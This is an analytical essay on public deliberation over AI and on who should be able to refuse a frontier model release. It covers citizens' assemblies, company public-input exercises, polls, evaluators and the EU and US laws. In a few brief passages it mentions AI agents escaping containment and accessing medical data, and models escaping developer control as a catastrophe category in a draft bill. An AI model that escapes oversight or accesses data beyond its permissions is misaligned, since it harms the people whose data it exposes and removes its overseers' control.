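Whoever sets the question can rule out some answers before the panel meets. In November 1997 the French government authorised farmers to grow Bt176, a maize engineered to resist insects and a weedkiller. It announced a public debate on genetically modified organisms, using the Danish model, in the same press release. Campaign groups complained that the government was presenting the public with a fait accompli.

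Marris and Joly found that officials saw the conference as a way out of a political and economic deadlock. France was holding up European approval of several modified crops, and the United States was pressing for access to the market. The organisers had six months to prepare, about half the time the Danish Board considered necessary. The conference took place in June 1998, during the football World Cup in France. The complaint about the maize was fair, but the government had also promised to approve no modified plants other than maize until the debate ended, so the panel could still have influenced those decisions. IIED's *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the event with a Swiss conference on electricity held a month earlier, and also stresses the importance of framing.

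In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a less obvious case, a Danish conference held in May 2003 on environmental economics. This method puts prices on things such as clean air so that officials can weigh them against costs. A new government had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute for this work under the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, a controversial critic of environmentalists. The Board wanted to avoid a fight for or against the method, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses. The Board's reading material began with the assumption that the method would become more influential.

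The panel gave what Blok calls a "yes but". It thought the method could be a useful practical tool under certain conditions, such as stating uncertainties openly and leaving ethical decisions to politicians. Blok thinks the framing probably encouraged a conditional answer, because an outright rejection would have seemed naive when the government was already committed. He doesn't accuse the Board of bias, and the panel was free to reject the method.

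Every assessment starts from some question, so framing isn't a reason to give up on panels. Organisers can reduce the problem by making refusal an explicit option and holding the conference before the decision is made. The question put to the 1995 gene therapy panel at least allowed it to say no.

### The influence of experts

A panel depends on experts for nearly everything it learns, and it can't check most of what they say. Critics of the 1994 British conference on plant biotechnology argued that the format strengthens the division between expert and lay knowledge and makes non-scientific objections seem less legitimate.

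The 2003 conference provides evidence for both sides. Nine of its 19 experts were economists, and seven of those specialized in environmental economics. Another expert, an environmental sociologist, argued that economists treat people as consumers and overlook their views as citizens. Parts of her presentation reappeared almost word for word in the panel's report, which seems like a lot of influence for one witness. But Blok relied on documents, his own attendance and an interview with the project coordinator. He had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he can't show whether she changed members' minds or put their existing views into better words than they could.

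The economists were the largest group and had the least success. The sociologist suggested a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 3%, a benefit of 100 kroner in 50 years counts as about 23 kroner today, while at zero it counts in full. Her suggestion forced the economists to defend their choices in public, and the panel could see that they disagreed among themselves. The panel recommended that experts from other disciplines help to design and check economic analyses.

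Lay people can therefore judge experts critically if the experts disagree in front of them, but they have little chance of finding what the experts have missed if they hear only from those who already agree. Blok advises organisers to choose experts with different disciplines, institutions and values, including some who understand both the technical and the ethical issues. In 2003 the most effective critics were the sociologist and a natural scientist, who both knew the economics well enough to challenge it.

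### Pressure to agree

The search for agreement can hide how divided a panel is. A government that receives a conditional yes would want to know whether all 14 panelists hold that view or whether seven supporters and seven opponents settled for it late at night. Blok thinks consensus may be too ambitious a goal in the most intractable controversies, and that conferences are often more valuable for making disagreements between experts public.

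Supporters can answer that members who need everyone's agreement have to deal with one another's objections, which a majority can ignore. newDemocracy adds that a consensus report puts a greater burden on anyone who advocates a policy outside the consensus. This gives an advisory report some force, but only if the consensus excludes something. A report that allows a product's release "with appropriate safeguards" would do little to constrain anyone who wants to release it.

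The UNU-CRIS manual has a better solution in its chapter on citizens' juries, a similar procedure in which the panel may vote. The manual advises juries to explain how they reached their recommendation, especially when the question calls for a yes or no. A jury can report votes, rankings, or the arguments for and against each option, and sponsors often find this more useful than the answer itself. A consensus conference could do the same while still seeking agreement. Its report could give the wording everyone accepts and record how many members would have preferred a refusal, and why.

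### Parliaments that ignore the result

Parliament's environmental policy group didn't discuss the panel's report on environmental economics. The project coordinator told Blok that this lack of interest was disappointing and unusual. But according to Participedia, it was generally rare for politicians to come to meetings about the Board's findings and listen openly, and its reports often arrived years before parliament considered an issue or a few months after it had decided.

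Blok explains the 2003 case by saying that the government had already committed itself to environmental economics. If he is right, a better report would have made little difference. A panel is more likely to influence politicians who are undecided, must decide soon, and control what happens. In the testing case, for example, parliament could change employment law.

A parliament may debate a technology without considering the public's most basic objections to it. In *Listened to, but not heard!*, Lassen (2018) compared public concerns about genetically modified food with debates in the Danish parliament in 2002 and 2015. Many people had fundamental objections to such food, especially that it seemed unnatural, but politicians did not consider these objections in either debate. Lassen warns that this neglect may undermine politicians' legitimacy and leave people disillusioned with parliamentary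 government.

Lassen's study is about parliament, so it doesn't show that lay panels fail to express these concerns. But the 2002 debate came three years after the Danish conference on modified food, and that panel's main recommendations were also about risk, information and market power. If some of its members thought the food wrong in itself, the others might not have agreed to say so in the report, and politicians reading it would not have seen this fundamental objection.

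## What the public has been asked about AI

People invited to discuss AI have rarely had the option of recommending against its deployment, whereas Denmark's gene therapy panel could have told parliament not to allow the treatment. AI companies have mostly asked the public how a model should behave, while universities and patient groups have asked what rules should govern AI. People are asked whether AI should be deployed mainly in surveys, which give them no say in what happens next.

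### How a model should behave

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help steer AI, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) analysed OpenAI's call for proposals and the teams' reports, and contacted members of six teams. OpenAI wanted methods that worked online and required each experiment to include at least 500 people. One of its sample questions was how far AI should be personalised. Most teams built variations on Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and a program looks for points of agreement.

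In one experiment, a chatbot talked with participants about how ChatGPT should respond to users with questions about abortion. It condensed what they said into cards, each describing a value, and participants voted on the cards. A participant could ask for neutral answers or for referral to a human adviser. But no instruction to ChatGPT could express the view that OpenAI shouldn't have released a chatbot at all.

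OpenAI announced in January 2024 that it would set up a team, Collective Alignment, to gather public input and build it into its models. In August 2025 the company compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2023, Collective Constitutional AI, with a non-profit organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project. A constitution here is a written list of principles that a company trains a model to follow. About 1,000 American adults used Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Roughly half the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The company trained two small research models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. They were about equally capable, and the public's model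 was less biased on a standard test. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

A Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab forum on how AI agents should behave came closer to the deployment question, because participants also judged where agents should be used. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were more cautious about riskier ones.

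### What rules should govern AI

In October 2025 the same Stanford group held a Deliberative Poll, which surveys people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a sample of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. The participants considered the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers predictive algorithms that help make decisions about people. The law doesn't deal with generative AI, so the poll didn't cover the release of a frontier model.

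In Ireland, IPPOSI, a platform of patient organisations, scientists and companies, asked a jury of 24 people for recommendations on using AI in healthcare. The jury met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The jurors called AI a defining opportunity for Ireland, but said it "should always work alongside humans". Taken literally, that rules out a hospital deploying AI to replace its clinicians.

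In spring 2026, 99 people met in Edinburgh for a one-day event that was less like a jury. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a stakeholder assembly, meaning a gathering of people with an interest in the subject. The assembly's recommendations to the Scottish and British governments covered skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight.

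The most fully documented panel met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend all four days. The organisers then drew 40 participants, weighting the draw by age, sex, education and politics.

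The organisers set AI as the topic, with no narrower question. Participants heard from experts and politicians, identified eight groups of issues, narrowed them to five, and wrote 20 proposals, by the centre's count. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for human-made work, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They also proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They said that an "all-AI" world was neither desirable nor appealing, and that people should be free not to use AI. But they didn't propose banning any system or halting development.

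The participants could have proposed a halt, since they chose the issues themselves. Among the public, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Perhaps the participants considered a halt and rejected it, or perhaps it never came up. The centre's summary of the expert sessions mentions how AI works, what resources it needs, Swiss initiatives and regulation, but no case for stopping.

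The organiser also had an interest in the outcome. The EPFL AI Center belongs to a technical university that does AI research, and EPFL professor Marcel Salathé gave the main introduction. One proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, and it lists EPFL among the possible recipients. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel pushed. But their average view of AI became more favourable during the event, and different speakers might have changed it differently. The centre plans to publicise the proposals but reports no commitment by any public authority to answer them.

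Ireland may hold a larger exercise. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, a parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology in its first interim report, in December 2025. The committee repeated the call six months later. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, said the assembly should consider "how the country should deal with this transformation" (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In that wording, the transformation is already settled. An assembly can also be asked whether a change should happen. An earlier Irish assembly considered whether to change the constitution's ban on abortion, and a referendum followed.

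### Asking whether a system should be developed

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 197 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of five imagined systems. One group of 100 read about systems that did professional work, such as that of a lawyer or a teacher, and the other 97 read about personal health tools. After each description, participants answered yes or no to the question "Do you think a technology like this should be developed?" They also gave a reason, named a condition that would change their answer, and said whether they would use the system.

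The researchers coded "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. If a share $y$ of participants answers yes, the average is $M = y - (1 - y)$, so the share can be recovered from the published averages:

$$y = \frac{1 + M}{2}$$

| Imagined system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition optimiser | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Digital medical advice | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
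| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

Overall, the answer was yes in 84% of cases for the personal tools and 59% for the professional ones. Participants were almost evenly divided on the AI lawyer, with 52% answering yes. Support tended to be lower for jobs that require more education and for health tools classed as riskier under European rules. Women and other non-male participants were less favourable than men. People who knew more about AI ethics were also less favourable, while frequent users of generative AI were more favourable.

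In the figures for the AI teacher, at least five people would use a system they thought nobody should develop. This is a small number, but it complicates the argument that people's willingness to buy a product shows it is worth having. A parent might use an AI teacher because the local school offers nothing else, and still prefer that it didn't exist. For the AI telemarketer, by contrast, many people would let others have a service they didn't want themselves.

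Mun and colleagues also sorted participants' reasons into two kinds. Cost-benefit reasoning weighs outcomes, such as time saved, while rule-based reasoning treats something as right or wrong in itself, as when a participant said of teaching that "a human touch is 100% necessary". Cost-benefit reasoning was more common for every system, and made up over 90% for the nutrition and IT systems. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the two systems with the least support, the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%).

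Almost everyone named a condition that would change their mind, although the survey encouraged this by asking them to complete a sentence such as "should not be developed if...". Across all ten systems, 53% of answers mentioned how well the system worked, 42% its effects on society, and 32% how people would use it, with some answers mentioning more than one. For the professional systems, effects on society was the most common, mentioned in 51% of answers. One participant, for instance, would turn against an AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. Testing a model can show whether it meets the conditions about performance, but not whether schools would use it that way.

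The study's participants don't represent any country's population, and they judged a few lines of description rather than a working product. An OpenAI model classified their reasons, and its agreement with human annotators on a sample of 100 ranged from moderate to almost perfect. None of the imagined systems was a frontier model, which could do all ten jobs. It isn't obvious how someone who wants the nutrition tool but rejects the AI teacher would answer a question about a model that would power both.

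### Polls on slowing or stopping AI

The best recent poll on the pace of AI comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In September 2026 it interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it too fast. The answers to this question don't show what respondents wanted done, since someone who chose "too fast" may want a slightly slower release schedule or a complete halt.

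The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a better idea of how people compare the options. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies. One of the policies was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Preferred | Rejected | Not sure |
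|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |

Support for the same ban falls from 63% when the alternative is no regulation to 21% when the alternative is standards. These results are consistent, because many people may rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But a pollster who asks only one of these questions can report a large majority for or against a ban, depending on which one they choose.

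In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, a result that is harder to reconcile with the low support for a ban. The two policies are close, since both make building conditional on proof. However, this question offered no alternative policy, while the other included a "standards" option with guardrails against AI evading human control. Voters who trusted those guardrails had less reason to want a ban. The institute also used volunteers from online panels, so its figures depend more on statistical adjustment than AP-NORC's do.

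Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults in summer 2025 favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. The question offered no other policy. In September 2026, the news site Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters backed a bill to pause AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These results can all be accurate because pausing, slowing and stopping are different proposals.

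A poll estimates what a whole population thinks now, when most people haven't studied the subject. A deliberating panel is too small to do that. Even a perfectly random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for AP-NORC. But panel members can learn about the subject, ask what "safe" means, attach conditions, or propose their own options, whereas poll respondents have to choose from the pollster's list. A Deliberative Poll has some of both advantages, because its sample is larger than most panels and its control groups help separate the effect of discussion from the effect of news during the same period.

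### Have organisers asked only about details?

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks the AI companies' exercises matter but fall short. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she objects that companies set the agenda and often exclude key questions, and that the results don't bind them. She also criticises online-only formats, narrow samples, and the exclusion of people who know nothing about AI. More broadly, she asks whether a process can provide democratic oversight of the organisation that commissioned it, or only makes that organisation look legitimate.

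Moats and Ganguly identify assumptions in OpenAI's programme that help explain what its teams left out. One is that participation should concern a single general-purpose model. People who start from such a model can discuss how to adjust it, but they have little opportunity to ask whether a particular job would be done better with a smaller tool or without one. One funded team, Ubuntu-AI, avoided this by working with artists in Africa, who helped decide what to build. The project was an image generator that would train on the artists' work with their consent and trace its outputs back to them for credit or payment.

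Another assumption is that one procedure will suit everyone. A second team, Inclusive AI, found that satisfaction with its process differed between people who trusted AI and people who didn't. OpenAI noted that people anxious about AI may have been less willing to take part. Their absence matters more when the question is whether to deploy a system than when it is how the system should behave, because the people who stay away are probably the most likely to oppose deployment. Using a chatbot to moderate the discussion may make the problem worse.

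Critics object that these consultations take the release of the models for granted. The organisers' defence is reasonable, but it makes the same assumption. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, argues that involving the public in shaping agents builds trust and helps align the tools with society's values. OpenAI acknowledged in its call that online methods would lose some benefits of meeting in person. How a chatbot discusses abortion with its users matters, and if companies are going to release these models anyway, it is better that they consult people about such things.

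The claim that the public has been consulted only about details is therefore too strong, but a narrower version of it holds up.

| Exercise | What organisers asked about | Could people say "do not deploy"? |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs, Collective Constitutional AI | How a model should behave | Not in a form the company could use |
| Irish health jury | The use of AI in healthcare | For particular uses |
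| Swiss assembly | Issues that participants chose | Yes, but they proposed no ban |
| Survey by Mun and colleagues | Whether to develop each of several imagined systems | Yes, with no effect on any product |
| AI Policy Institute poll | Choices between policies, including a ban | Yes, with no effect on any product |

The Swiss participants discussed large questions about taxes, jobs and the role of the state. None of these organisers both asked a panel whether a developer should release a particular frontier model and arranged for the answer to affect the decision.

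Public approval of an AI system would also have to specify what the system will be used for. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe how police in Delhi took facial recognition originally intended to find missing children and used it for general policing, accepting any match above an arbitrary 80% threshold. People who had approved the search for missing children would not have approved the wider use or the threshold by doing so.

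*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues for asking the public larger questions because an assembly can answer them without having to do technical work quickly. The essay describes assemblies as well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuit of it. Frontier developers currently set that level of risk themselves. An assembly could deliberate about it for months before any particular model is ready, but would struggle to diagnose a fault in a model due for release next week.

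Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want to go further, with a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI, independent of developers and national governments. They compare the race between developers to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each hunter will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each developer, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a developer thinks the others will slow down with probability $p$, it should join them when

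$$10p > 4$$

that is, when $p$ is above 40%. Outside evaluators could raise $p$ by checking whether each developer keeps its word. But developers choose the evaluators and define the thresholds, so Landemore and Tang think that rivals also need a witness whom all of them find credible.

The proposal depends on those payoffs. If a developer or government would rather win the race than share a slowdown, it will keep racing even when it is certain the others will stop, and no witness can change that. An assembly might still influence such a government by making the public difficult to ignore. To do that, its members would have to be believed in Beijing as well as Washington, a much harder test than any national panel on AI has faced.

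## Who should be able to refuse a release

A citizens' assembly can recommend against releasing a model, but someone else needs the power to stop the release. That power could belong to the developer, an independent evaluator, a regulator, a court, or a legislature advised by citizens. Developers now make nearly all these decisions. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, while American state laws on frontier models mainly require companies to disclose what they do about risk.

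None of the five is the best choice on every count.

| Who could refuse | Knowledge of the model | Incentives | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model, the test results and the staff who built it | Earns money from releases | Can stop within a day | Nobody elected it |
| Independent evaluator | Good, if the developer gives it access | Depends on who pays it | Weeks | Expertise, but no public mandate |
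| Regulator | Depends on whom it can hire and what it can demand | No profit from a release, but exposed to political pressure and blame | Days to months | Good, if a law sets out its powers |
| Court | Learns what the two sides present | Judges have no stake | Days for an emergency order, years for a full case | Good for applying a law, poor for choosing how much risk society accepts |
| Legislature advised by citizens | Little about any one model | Answers to voters, and hears from lobbyists | Months or years | The best of the five |

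### Developers

In late September 2026, the day after the news that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the news site Transformer published an essay that praised the decision and objected to who had made it. Jackson argues roughly as follows:

1. A developer makes more money if it has the best model on the market. After the cancellation, some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic.
2. Even if one developer behaves well, its competitors may not. Those that are behind, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns.
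3. Outsiders have to trust the developer to fix the model and contain it in the meantime. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed medical data.
4. Governments should therefore assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

The cancellation is some evidence against the first premise, since OpenAI gave up a launch just before its annual developer event. But Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so caution may have suited the company that week. Outsiders also hear more often about the models a company holds back than about the doubts it overruled.

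The case for letting governments refuse a release also assumes that they would decide better than companies. People who would leave the choice with companies doubt this, and can point out that developers know the most. California's law relies on companies to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes developers as judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given how they plan to deploy the model.

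A developer can also refuse on weaker evidence than anyone else. OpenAI needed only two disappointing evaluations to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, while a regulator would have had to show that the model broke a rule. Some people think the choice belongs to whoever made the product, as one reader commented under Jackson's essay.

These are good reasons for developers to keep the power to refuse, and hardly anyone wants to take it away. The dispute is about what happens when a developer wants to release a model and others think it shouldn't. The developer's superior knowledge counts for less in that case, because it also has a financial interest in the release. A company can also loosen its own rules. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their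 safety protocols.

Some developers agree that they shouldn't decide alone. An OpenAI executive told Politico, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, which quotes the remark, suggests that leading firms may want to gain legitimacy from the state and keep out competitors. Even if they do, their proposal could still be right. Their possible self-interest is a better reason to check who would qualify for a licence than to reject licensing.

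### Independent evaluators

Evaluators who don't work for the developer can avoid its conflict of interest. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says this independence extends to choosing which risks to test for.

However, evaluators know much less than developers. They often have little time and limited information and access to the model, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

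Many lawmakers hope to solve this with independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American laws and bills on the subject. California, Connecticut and Illinois have passed laws on outside evaluation, but none gives the evaluator a veto. In September 2026 California created an official designation for verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. Connecticut is trying out up to five of them, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028.

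Kalkar and colleagues don't want evaluators to have one, because deciding which risks justify government action is a political choice. Instead they propose rules to make the findings trustworthy:

- The evaluator writes down its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before testing starts.
- If the company objects to a request for information, a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.
- The evaluator may report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company can't earn a pass by withholding information.
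- A finding applies only to the version and the use that the evaluator examined.

A report of insufficient evidence is useful only if somebody treats it as a reason to hold the model back. Under the current state laws, a developer could receive such a report and still release the model the next day.

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators may compete to be cheap and undemanding. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund. They also warn that qualified evaluators are few and often belong to the same social circles as the developers' staff, so even a well-funded evaluator may share the developer's assumptions.

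An industry body could give evaluators more power without making them part of the government. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency and can fine or expel them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before deployment. If such a body could expel members, its refusal to approve a release would matter, but only to companies that need to belong to it.

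### How companies respond to evaluators' findings

Evaluators might not need a veto if companies acted on their findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that such evaluations matter. Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

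| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard by developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Of these 211, findings with documented uptake in public policy | 40 (19%) |
| Of these 40, cases involving binding action | 1 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
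| Of these 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

The study counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a fault without mentioning the evaluator would therefore count as not having responded.

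Companies may stay silent for several reasons. They may not want to tell attackers about a weakness, may already have known about the fault, or may think the evaluator was wrong. They may also have an agreement that limits what anyone publishes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible term that would let a developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates.

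A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let $a$ be the share of significant findings that companies acted on, and $d$ the share of those actions that they publicly credited to the finding. The study found 25 documented responses among 179 findings, so

$$a \times d = \frac{25}{179} \approx 0.14$$

If companies publicly credited half of their fixes, they acted on about 28% of the findings. If they credited one in five, they acted on about 70%. The result could therefore mean either that companies neglected most of the findings or that they acted on most of them and rarely said so.

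The 86% figure therefore shows that outsiders can't tell whether companies ignored most warnings, so a government can't rely on publication alone to make companies respond. A citizen who wants to know whether a developer fixed a dangerous fault usually has to rely on what the developer says.

Secrecy explains the policy figures less well, because laws and formal orders are usually public. Only one of the 211 adverse findings was followed by binding action, which suggests that evaluators' warnings rarely lead to enforceable decisions. Officials may have thought some findings didn't justify an order, but for most of the period they also had few legal powers to issue one.

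### Powers under current law

The European Commission has the clearest power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act these are requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's court.

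Providers don't need the European Commission's approval before they release a model, so officials may begin evaluating it after millions of people have started using it. The Commission also can't recall open weights, and it can remove a model only from the European market.

California's SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. If that framework promised not to release a certain kind of model, releasing one would break the law. But most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can also avoid a penalty by making vaguer promises.

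The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature amended the act to drop that rule and follow California's approach. From January 2027, developers must publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

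| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who could stop a release under it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Breach of the rules for models, or systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody | None, though the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Nobody | None, though the state can seek fines |
| US export controls | In force, used on models in June | Commerce Department | National security |
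| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Federal government | Catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of specified catastrophes |

### The American export controls of June 2026

In June the US government showed that it could withdraw a model from the public without any law on AI releases. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to cover, and developers would give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before giving it to other "trusted partners". The order said it did not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that courts would have struck down a mandatory scheme because it would need a basis in statute.

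Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable that week. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it didn't order a general shutdown, according to the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

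OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced that it would first release the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a general launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat, so the review was not really voluntary. The argument is good, although OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate.

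Supporters of a regulator say it doesn't profit from releases, can compel companies to hand over evidence, and acts for the public. In this case, the government acted fast. Anthropic received the directive on a Friday afternoon, and the models were offline by that night. But the company said the directive didn't specify the national security concern. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

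The administration completed its review framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Under secret rules, an administration could give early access to its own party and withhold it from the opposition, or delay a release by a company that had annoyed the president.

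This objection is serious when an official has unlimited discretion, but weaker when a regulator's statute specifies the grounds for refusal, sets deadlines, requires published reasons and allows an appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and asks Congress to add mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the restriction.

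Regulators are also biased toward refusing releases, because people blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few notice the benefits they missed when an official refuses a model. Rules can reduce this bias but not eliminate it. Deadlines help, and so would requiring officials to estimate what the public loses from each refusal.

### The federal bills and Anthropic's court test

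The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a stronger version of the American review. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It would require evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department to assess the largest frontier developers every six months, and the government could stop the deployment of risky models. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

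On 16 October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe it, stopping a model would work like this:

1. An outside evaluator, whom the developer may pay, assesses the company and its models. If it finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing.
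2. The Commerce Department decides whether to ask a federal court in Washington to stop the release or use of the model. It has to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
3. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.
4. The judge may then suspend the model. No other federal department or official may do so.

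The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

A court has some advantages as the body that decides. Judges don't sell models or run for re-election on AI policy (federal judges serve for life), and they hear both sides and usually give their reasons in public. If the June directive had needed a judge's approval, the government would have had to name its concern. Hashim thinks the experience with the directive explains the draft, which he sees as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

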